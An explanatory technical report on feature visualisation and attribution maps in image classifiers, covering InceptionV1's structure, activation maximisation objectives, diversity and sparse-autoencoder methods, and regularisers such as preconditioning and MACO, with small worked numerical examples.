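# Feature visualisation and attribution maps in image networks, and how activation strength changes what they mean

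## What units, activations and the two kinds of picture are

Feature visualisation and attribution maps are two families of methods that produce pictures for studying neural networks that process images. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic image, altered step by step until a chosen part of the network responds to it strongly. An attribution map starts from an existing image, such as a photograph of a dog, and marks how much each position contributed to a chosen response, such as the network's score for "dog". People use these pictures to check whether a classifier relies on the right evidence, and to work out what the thousands of detectors inside it do. Most of the classic work concerns convolutional networks, so the field's vocabulary comes from them.

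### A layer as a block of numbers

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. Each convolutional layer uses filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training, to turn the block of numbers it receives into a new block. To apply a filter, the network takes a small window of the incoming block (say 3 by 3 positions, through its full depth), multiplies each number in the window by the matching weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the window along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A filter applied at every position in this way is a channel. A layer has many channels, and their outputs are stacked into a block where each number is identified by its two position coordinates and its channel, written [x, y, channel].

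*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures this block as a cube that one can slice in different ways. A slice at one channel is an activation map, the output of one detector across the whole image. A slice at one x, y position lists every detector's output at that spot. The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. In the list of things one can maximise in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a neuron is a single cell of the cube, but elsewhere it often means a whole channel. A *unit* is any part of a network whose response is a single number or one map of numbers. The term covers single cells, whole channels and directions, which are weighted mixes of channels.

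Most of the well-known examples use InceptionV1, which many papers call GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and it set a new state of the art. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, most of them inside nine "Inception modules" named 3a to 5b. Each module runs filters of width 1, 3 and 5 alongside a pooling step, which keeps only the largest number in each small window, and stacks the results. Module 3b puts out 480 channels on a grid of 28 by 28, or 376,320 numbers for one image. Module 5b puts out 1,024 channels on a grid of 7 by 7.

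InceptionV1 is appealing partly because of its size. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, counting each channel once, and Distill, an online journal that ran a series of articles on the network, thought a group could work through that many. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say they chose it because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. Readers should therefore be a little careful when a method gives tidy pictures on InceptionV1, because the network may be an easy test.

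### From weighted sum to class score

The weighted sum plus its bias is the pre-activation. In InceptionV1, the output of every convolution then goes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the activation. Pre-activations of −1 and −500 therefore both give an activation of zero, although a unit at −1 is much closer to firing (having an activation above zero).

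In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) measured this for channel 379 of module 3b, written 3b:379, which responds to curves of one orientation. Its pre-activation averages about −200 across the ImageNet dataset, and it fires in 11% of cases. In the other 89% the activation is zero, and only the pre-activation shows how strongly the rest of the network inhibited the channel.

A single number in 3b depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of that part. Start from 1, and for each layer add (k − 1) × S. Here k is the width of the layer's window, and S is the product of the strides of all the layers before it, a stride being the number of positions by which a window moves at each step. In InceptionV1 the path with the widest filters runs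 through a convolution of width 7 and stride 2, a pooling step of width 3 and stride 2, a convolution of width 3, another pooling step of width 3 and stride 2, and then the width-5 filters of 3a and 3b. The sum is

1 + 6×1 + 2×2 + 2×4 + 2×4 + 4×8 + 4×8 = 91

so a cell of 3b can respond to a patch at most 91 pixels wide, out of 224. In practice the patch is smaller. Pixels near the centre have more paths by which to affect the result, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence follows a bell curve and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field. Receptive fields also explain something that puzzles people when they first see feature visualisations of early layers, namely that they look like wallpaper. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* points out that each cell of 3a covers only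 a small field, so an image made for a whole channel shows a tiling of such fields.

InceptionV1 ends by averaging each of the 1,024 channels over its grid and computing 1,000 scores from the averages, one per class, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits S into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k, so every probability depends on every logit. Adding 10 to all 1,000 logits changes none of the probabilities. The probability of "goose" can rise without any more evidence for a goose, because the logits of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). When they tried maximising the probability instead, the pictures were less clear.

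### Two questions, two pictures

Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a unit responds to in general, without reference to a particular photograph. The picture usually starts as noise, and the result should hold for the unit on any image. They use attribution to find out what in a particular image caused a particular response, and the result holds only for that image.

Channel 3b:379 shows why one might want both kinds of picture. Activation maximisation, which changes an input step by step to make a unit's activation as large as possible, gave Cammarata and colleagues pictures of curves every time they used it on this channel. But many of the real images that activate the channel most strongly show clocks. An activation is a single number and doesn't identify which part of the image produced it, so someone who saw only those photographs might well decide that the channel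 detects clocks. Attribution, applied to each photograph, pointed to the curves in it.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) lists relevance maps, attribution maps, saliency maps, sensitivity maps and activation heatmaps as terms for much the same thing. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses "feature visualisation" for pictures derived from particular photographs, which this report groups with attribution.

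Most of this loose usage is harmless, but confusing activation maps with attribution maps is not. Both usually appear as a heatmap laid over a photograph. An activation map shows where and how strongly a channel responded, but not whether the response affected anything later in the network. An attribution map shows how much each position contributed to a chosen later result, such as a logit or a unit's activation. Many attribution methods can give negative values, which mark positions that counted against the result, whereas an activation map taken after ReLU has no negative values.

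The part of an image that most strongly activates a channel can differ from the part that most affects the classification. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded how the network's output changed as they covered each part. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They attribute this to the classifier using many channels at once. In both cases, the strongest channel's activation map would have been misleading as an explanation of the decision.

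### How the methods developed

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, and strictly speaking they maximised the pre-activation. They tried nine random starting points per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. The agreement broke down with patches 20 pixels wide, though they thought convolutional networks might restore it. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They also used the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels of a given photograph to draw a saliency map, so both kinds of picture came from the same calculation. At about the same time, Zeiler and Fergus projected single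 activations back through the layers to the pixels that had produced them. The pictures showed faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, so they chose smaller filters and a shorter stride, and the new network classified better.

The pictures became widely known in 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog. They generated a picture of a banana from random noise, which worked only once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in natural images. Their pictures of dumbbells included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without one. They also took ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer had detected, which turned clouds into birds. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream*. *Feature Visualization* moved from whole layers to single units and described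 feature visualisation and attribution as separate lines of research. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined the two in one interface, which shows a picture of what each channel detects next to a measure of how much it contributed to the class.

Erhan and colleagues noted that activation maximisation works on any network whose gradients one can compute, and researchers have since applied it beyond convolutional channels. They use it on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also use it on sparse autoencoder latents, which are directions in a layer's activations found by a second network trained to rebuild those activations from few active parts. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, attached a model of the human visual cortex to a later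 Inception network and made images to maximise the predicted response of each of five brain regions. They then showed the images to people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, images made for that region produced a stronger response than images made for the others.

### How strong was the response?

Suppose a channel's activation map peaks at 10 for one photograph and at 200 for another, and the two maps have the same spatial pattern. If the plotting software gives the brightest colour to the largest value in each map, which is a common default, the heatmaps will look identical even though one response is twenty times stronger than the other.

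Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had the same problem with a different kind of display. They covered a photograph with a grid of small feature visualisations, one for each position, but the grid didn't show the magnitude of the activations, so they resized each cell to match its activation. *Feature Visualization* explains that optimisation generally gives only one extreme example of what excites a unit, while real images can be found at every level of activation.

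A raw activation value is not very informative by itself, since an activation of 100 may be routine for one channel and close to the maximum for another. Activation magnitude therefore means how large an activation is relative to the same unit's range on real images.

This matters mainly because a unit's weak response may not be a fainter version of its strong one. Cammarata and colleagues raise the possibility that a unit could fire strongly for one kind of thing and weakly for a second, unrelated kind, or behave quite differently everywhere below its extremes. For such a unit, two heatmaps with the same colours may mark different things.

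## Choosing what to maximise and running the optimisation

Activation maximisation needs a number that the network computes from an image, such as the activation of one channel. Call that number f(x), where x is the image written out as a list of pixel values. The aim is to find

x* = argmax f(x)

which means the image x* for which f is largest. Nobody can try every possible image, so the search climbs from a starting point:

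1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how fast f would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly.
4. Move every pixel a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when f has almost ceased to rise or after a fixed number of steps.

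Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that this optimisation uses much the same calculation as training a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. They ran 1,000 steps per picture. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.

The optimisation finds a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might score higher, so the starting point can affect the result.

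### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the unit computes f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). The input (0.6, 0.8), which stands in for a real image, gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. Scaling both pixels by ten raises the activation to 10, and scaling them by a hundred raises it to 100, so the activation has no maximum unless the size of the input is limited.

Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by rescaling the image after every step to the average length of the examples in their dataset. Suppose the length here must be 1. The gradient is (3, −1) wherever the unit is firing, so a step of size 0.1 from (0.6, 0.8) leads to (0.9, 0.7). Rescaling gives (0.79, 0.61), with an activation of 1.75. The next two steps raise the activation to 2.29 and 2.63, and the optimisation ends at (0.95, −0.32) with an activation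 of 3.16, about three times that of the "real" input.

The optimum is the weights (3, −1) scaled down to length 1. The same holds for any unit in a network's first layer, so for those units one could display the filter as an image instead. Deeper units take their input from other channels, so their weights do not form a picture.

The optimum also has a negative second pixel, so it could not be a real image if pixel values, like brightness, were never negative. The best permitted input would then be (1, 0), with an activation of 3. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping their digit images within the valid range and got worse pictures.

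If the optimisation starts from (−0.6, 0.8), the pre-activation is −2.6 and the ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to the pixels leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Maximising the pre-activation instead of the ReLU output avoids this.

Other researchers limit the size of the image with a penalty. Simonyan and colleagues maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², the logit of class c for the image I minus a constant λ times the squared length of the image. For the two-pixel unit, the best image is then (3, −1)/(2λ). Its direction is the same as before, but its length, and therefore the activation, depends on λ. A λ of 1.58 gives length 1, and halving λ doubles the activation. So when a synthetic image activates a unit far more than any photograph does, part of the gap may come from a setting the researchers chose.

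### What to put in place of f

| Objective | Number to maximise | What the picture concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one cell, [x, y, channel] | one detector at one position |
| Channel | a channel's activations, summed over all positions | one detector, anywhere in the image |
| Layer | the squares of all activations in a layer, summed | whatever the layer already responds to |
| Direction | a weighted sum of channels | a combination of detectors |
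| Logit | the score for one class | the evidence for that class |
| Probability | the softmax output for one class | that class against all the others |

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. DeepDream uses the layer objective, which squares the activations and so exaggerates what is already in a photograph. The gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation, so a channel with an activation of 10 contributes ten times as much to the gradient on the pixels as a channel with an activation of 1, other things being equal.

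The channel objective can also be used with vision transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one of the numbers that the transformer keeps for every patch as a channel and combined its values over all patches. They also maximised logits in three convolutional networks and one transformer. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but Zhu and Cangelosi judged the transformer's images more diffuse, without clear boundaries between objects.

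Maximising a logit usually gives a clearer picture than maximising a probability. The common explanation is that the optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the other logits. If "goose" and "swan" both have a logit of 5 and every other class has a negligible score, lowering the swan logit to 2 raises the probability of "goose" from 0.5 to 0.95.

Another possibility, mentioned in *Feature Visualization*, is that the softmax is hard to optimise through. The gradient of a probability P with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which is tiny when a network with 1,000 classes starts from noise, since P may be around 0.001. A known remedy is to maximise the logarithm of the probability, S_c − log Σ exp(S_k), which has its peak at the same image. *Feature Visualization* found that this worked no better than the raw probability. That result does not settle whether the softmax is hard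 to optimise through, because the two gradients differ only in length, and Adam largely compensates for length. The article also notes that probabilities work well when a generative model confines the search to realistic images.

Maximising a logit has its own drawback, because other classes can still score higher. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) maximised the logit for "grocery store" and got some images that the network labelled most confidently as "custard apple" or "fig". They did not see this as a problem, because many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit.

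Sometimes the objective should include the alternatives to the target. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, made images for a model of the brain instead of a classifier. TRIBE v2 uses the internal activations of a video network to predict the response a brain scanner would measure at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They wanted an image for each of seven visual regions, but predictions for neighbouring regions are correlated, so maximising the response of one region alone tended to produce images that drove many regions at once. They therefore maximised the average predicted response in the target region minus the average over the rest of the cortex. This did not fully separate the regions. The image for V3 still produced a higher predicted response in neighbouring V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179).

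### Getting more than one picture of a unit

One optimised image can give too narrow an idea of what a unit detects. For example, the ordinary feature visualisation of channel 143 in module 4a of InceptionV1 has eyes and downward-curving edges, so the channel seems to detect the tops of dogs' heads.

To test such a reading, *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from one another. The term comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. For each image one computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

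G[i, j] = Σ over x, y of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term then compares the Gram matrices of every pair of images a and b, each written out as one long list of numbers:

C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when their entries are in the same proportions and 0 when the two images have no co-active pairs in common. Because of the minus sign, maximising C makes the images less similar. Summing over positions discards the layout, so moving the same dog's head to another corner does little to increase C.

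With this term, some of the images for channel 143 had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them had fur. The better guess is therefore that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Pushing the images to differ can introduce irrelevant details, often eyes. It can also divide things up unnaturally. For a channel in 5a that responds to balls, it produced various ball-like objects but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Each image is still optimised to maximise the channel, so the set shows different ways to get a strong response but not what produces a weak one.

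Nguyen and colleagues get variety by changing the starting image instead. For a class, they take its roughly 1,300 training images and record the 4,096 activations that each produces near the end of the network. They reduce these to two dimensions, group the images into ten clusters, and average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Each blurred average then replaces noise as the starting image for an ordinary optimisation run. For "bell pepper" this gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. For "movie theater" it gave both rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. The differences look more natural than those from a diversity term, but the method can start only from kinds of image already in the dataset.

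### When a channel is the wrong thing to visualise

For channel 55 of module 4e, the diversity term produced cats, foxes and cars, which are less closely related than red and green peppers. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and more pictures of it will not reveal a single meaning. *Feature Visualization* concludes that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

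One can also maximise a direction instead of a single channel. The activations of all channels at one position form a vector h, and a direction v assigns a weight to each channel. The standard objective is the dot product h · v. Maximising the sum of the directions for a "black and white" channel and a "mosaic" channel, for instance, produced a black and white mosaic. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single channels.

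A large dot product can come from an h that is merely large. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes an objective that puts more weight on the angle between the two vectors:

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

If v = (1, 0), the vector h = (10, 10) has a dot product of 10 with v, and h = (8, 0) has a dot product of 8. The first therefore scores higher under the plain objective, although half of its activation is in a channel where v is zero. With n = 1, the scores are 7.07 and 8, so the second scores higher. Some researchers maximise the cosine alone, which gives (0.01, 0) the same score as (100, 0), so the finished picture may correspond to a very weak response. Anyone who uses a cosine objective should therefore report the activation as well.

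A common way to find a direction to visualise is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of images that contain a concept from those of images that don't, and to use its weights as v. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a probe can be accurate while relying on things other than the concept. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a network called ResNet50 and got an average accuracy of 81%. They then trained a second set in which the "positive" images were ones that the first probes had mistaken for the concept, so none contained it. These still reached 74%. Feature visualisation shows what a direction responds to, which may differ from the concept it is named after. When they applied activation maximisation to ordinary probes, the pictures for "boat" contained water and those for "car" contained road. Probes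 that they had fitted to the outlines of the objects gave pictures with less background.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled data. They rebuild each activation vector as a constant plus a sum of a few learned directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. They are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has channels by spreading each feature over several channels.

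In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found a family of curve detectors in module 3b, including 3b:379, but the family had no detectors for some orientations. Several of the autoencoders' latents responded to curves at the missing orientations, so the network represented those curves, but not in any single channel.

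The autoencoders also split some polysemantic channels. One channel in 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active latents. The double-curve latent's maximum activation fell, while the single-curve latents' maximum activations rose. This suggests that what counts as one feature depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic count.

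The same procedure can maximise a latent if we attach the autoencoder's encoder to the network and compute the gradient through both. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, after retraining it on ten classes. For one latent, the noise turned first into circular shapes and then into objects with the texture of golf balls. Flovik had picked that latent because it was dominant for the golf-ball class, so the image mostly confirms what was already expected. Flovik's latents can also be negative, and a maximised image shows only what makes a latent strongly positive.

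*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compares maximising a raw channel in one layer of Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images, with maximising a latent of an autoencoder trained on the same layer. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, even though the optimiser raised its activation to 14.3, well above its normal range of 3 to 5. One latent gave strokes running from top left to bottom right on every run, with an activation of up to 10.6 against a normal maximum of 3 to 4. The latent's dataset examples shared only a diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice without the synthetic images.

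Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference to the autoencoder. That is plausible, but they also used different constraints and starting images for the two kinds of target, and they judged the results by eye.

### Which run to keep

Running the optimisation from different starting points gives several images, but a paper usually has room for only one. Erhan and colleagues listed three options: average the images, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. They kept the one with the highest activation out of nine. Most of their runs produced much the same image, so the choice made little difference.

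Bladon and Bent ran the optimisation five times for each brain region, with 3,000 steps per run. All five images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, contained eye-like shapes, noses or jaw outlines, but the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. Colour and greyscale versions of the face image scored almost the same (0.343 and 0.339), yet the colour version had a layer of fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent conclude that activation is a weak guide to how recognisable an image will be, and they advise choosing a representative image by looking at them.

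This advice is risky because someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one, and the published picture will then seem to be stronger evidence than it is. In their own figure, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They say so in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the grid will think the method more reliable than it was.

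Showing every run with its activation avoids the choice and lets readers see how far the runs agree, which is itself evidence. Another raw channel in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study gave butterfly shapes under one condition and, under two others, noise that changed from run to run. Showing only one lucky run would have hidden that variation. Even when runs agree, people may still be unable to name the feature. Bladon and Bent's images for a region that responds to places were the most consistent of the seven sets, but they showed parallel lines that did not look much like places.

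### Aiming below the maximum

The best greyscale face image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph, so the ratio is rough, but it raises the question of whether to look for the maximum at all.

The two-pixel unit shows why aiming for a lower activation is harder. Only one input of length 1 gives an activation of 3.16, but two very different ones, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), give exactly 1.0. With thousands of pixels, vast numbers of images would reach a moderate target, so the method needs some way to choose among them.

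Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose according to how natural an image is. They ask for a range of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while its average activation reaches a target level. The solution is to draw each image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how common the image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and a higher target means a larger β. An image that is 100 times rarer than another must have an activation higher by 4.6/β to be drawn equally often. In practice they use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages, and add a push towards higher activation at each stage. *VITAL* (2025) gives up maximisation in another way: it optimises an image until the activations in each channel have a distribution like the one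 that a set of real images produces.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 latents from the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for a recent form of activation maximisation. They had tuned both methods to reach similar activations, averaging 16.2 and 16.5, so the improvement can't come from aiming at a lower activation. It more likely comes from the diffusion model, which keeps the images realistic.

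## Keeping the optimised image free of noise

Activation maximisation with no constraint on the image rarely produces anything a person can interpret. The image fills with fine speckle that strongly activates the unit. Researchers call this speckle high-frequency noise because its brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't help. In a long enough run, traces of what the unit detects in photographs do appear, but the speckle still dominates.

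Nearly every method for making readable pictures adds a regulariser, which is a penalty, random transformation or other constraint that steers the optimised image away from noise. Regularisers differ in how much they assume about what an image should look like, and the more they assume, the harder it is to treat the finished picture as evidence about the network.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the gradient. To compute it, the software works backwards through the layers, and each input position collects a contribution from every window that covered it. Take a one-dimensional convolution of width 3 and stride 2. Its windows cover positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so positions 3 and 5 lie in two windows and the rest lie in one. If every weight is 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the gradients at the seven positions are

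1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

The alternation comes from the spacing of the windows, not the image. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some positions receive four times the gradient of others, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Every optimisation step then adds a faint checkerboard to the image. The first convolution of InceptionV1 has width 7 and stride 2, so each position falls in three or four windows per direction and the imbalance is milder, at most 16 to 9. The extreme case is a convolution of width 1 and stride 2, where three quarters of the input positions receive no gradient. ResNet50 contains such layers, as *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out.

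Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position that held the largest value in each window. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of a ResNet50's gradient lay in the high frequencies and found a jump at each max-pooling step. The high-frequency part was smaller when they used average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window. An untrained ResNet50 behaved much like the trained one, so at least some of the noise comes from the architecture rather than from training.

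The gradient can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy image does produce a high activation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them slightly, in the right direction, raises a unit's pre-activation by 0.001. If these effects add up, changing all of them raises it by about 150, even if no visible shape appears.

Adversarial examples seem to work in a similar way. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. *Feature Visualization* describes the two phenomena as closely related, but notes that nobody fully understands why the patterns form. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note that networks trained to resist adversarial examples show the noise less often, which is some evidence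 for the link. Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients might make networks easier to fool, because small changes to a few pixels would have outsized effects, but they did not investigate this.

So the noise reflects something true about the unit, but it is not much use for understanding how the unit behaves on photographs.

### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

A simple way to reduce noise is to maximise f(x) − λ TV(x), where TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some versions square each difference. With squares, the row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. If λ is 1, the alternating row scores higher only if its activation is more than 2 above that of the row with a single edge.

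The penalty also applies to real edges. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 over the same four pixels has a total variation of only 1/3, so the optimisation favours a soft transition over a sharp one. Flovik used this penalty to visualise sparse autoencoder latents, together with random transformations of the image and a penalty on large pixel values.

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with a certain width and direction. A wave's magnitude is the contrast between its stripes, and its phase is their position. Blurring weakens narrow stripes more than broad ones, so it amounts to penalising each wave's squared magnitude, more heavily for narrower stripes. Mike Tyka replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar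 brightness. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a slight improvement.

These penalties suppress fine detail that the unit responds to as well as noise, so a unit that prefers narrow stripes will look as if it prefers something smoother.

### Moving the image between steps

Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each gradient calculation. The optimisation then favours patterns that keep the unit active on average across these transformations over those that activate it only in one exact position.

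Shifting also evens out the checkerboard. If one step adds the pattern 1, 2, 1, 2 and the next adds it one pixel over, as 2, 1, 2, 1, the sum is 3, 3, 3, 3. Odena and colleagues got severe checkerboards when they ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position, and much weaker ones when they moved the network at each step.

The transformations must be small for the picture to show position or orientation. Random rotations through a full circle would hide the orientation that a curve detector such as 3b:379 responds to.

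Random transformations also lower the activation that the optimisation reaches. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. A standard method reached an average logit of 12.4 without the transformations and 3.22 with them. Activations are therefore comparable only between pictures made with the same settings.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* also has the optimiser adjust the image's wave coefficients instead of its pixels. The software scales these coefficients and converts them to pixels before each pass through the network. The scaling favours low-frequency waves because, in photographs, a wave's magnitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.

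Suppose a wave that repeats k times across the image has magnitude z/k, where z is the coefficient the optimiser adjusts. Adam changes all coefficients by roughly similar amounts, say 0.05. The wave with one cycle then changes by 0.05, while the finest wave in a 224-pixel image, which has 112 cycles, changes by only about 0.0004. The broad layout therefore forms quickly, while fine detail builds up slowly and only where the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction.

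Colours need similar treatment. In photographs, a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue too, but the gradient can change each of them separately. The remedy is to measure these correlations in the training images and let the optimiser adjust mixtures of colours. With just red and green and a correlation of 0.9, the mixtures could be

red = u
green = 0.9u + 0.44v

Changing u moves both colours together, much as a change in lighting would, while changing v moves only green, and by less than half as much.

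This change of variables, known as preconditioning, doesn't rule out any images. The noisy image is still available and has the same activation, so it is unclear whether preconditioning counts as a regulariser or just speeds up the search. *Feature Visualization* has evidence for both. Ordinary optimisation keeps improving over exponentially longer runs, which suggests that it would reach a similar result, but more slowly. On the other hand, preconditioning reduces the noise even with every regulariser switched off.

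Most of the pictures in the article come from one recipe that combines preconditioning with random transformations. Each step goes as follows:

1. Convert the stored coefficients into pixels and pad the image by 16 pixels, which prevents artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
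5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding and run the result through the network.
7. Compute the gradient with respect to the coefficients and update them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.

The full run takes 2,560 steps. Researchers still use versions of this recipe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made their probe pictures with a later implementation, after noting that plain optimisation often produces artefacts like those in adversarial examples. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combines wave coefficients and colour correction with random transformations over 2,048 steps, and adds pixel noise that fades during the run.

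*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) gets a similar effect without Fourier transforms. It builds the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from a single pixel to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size, and optimises them all at once. The single-pixel layer sums the gradient over the whole image, so a checkerboard of positive and negative values cancels out, while a consistent push towards a darker image adds up.

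Fort and Whitaker tested this on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Using random shifts and several CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave recognisable scenes. They conclude that CLIP contains rich knowledge of how to generate images. That may be right, but some of how the pictures look comes from the text they chose. For one set of pictures, they also maximised the match to phrases such as "volumetric lighting" and minimised the match to "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the optimisation from spelling out the caption in the picture.

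### MACO: fixing the contrast of every wave

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used its wave coefficients to make pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. They found that the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, and they say that adding more transformations does not fix this.

Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), gives each wave a fixed magnitude r, equal to its average over a large set of photographs. The optimiser can change only the phases φ:

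x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. The optimiser can shift each wave's stripes but cannot make them stronger, so it cannot concentrate energy in the fine ones. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because psychological experiments have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The method needs no penalty weight λ, and its only transformations are adding random noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image. A run takes 256 steps.

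The "magnitude" in MACO is the contrast of a wave in the image, not the magnitude of a unit's activation. MACO holds this contrast constant and pushes the activation as high as it can, so a MACO picture is no guide to what the unit does at moderate activation.

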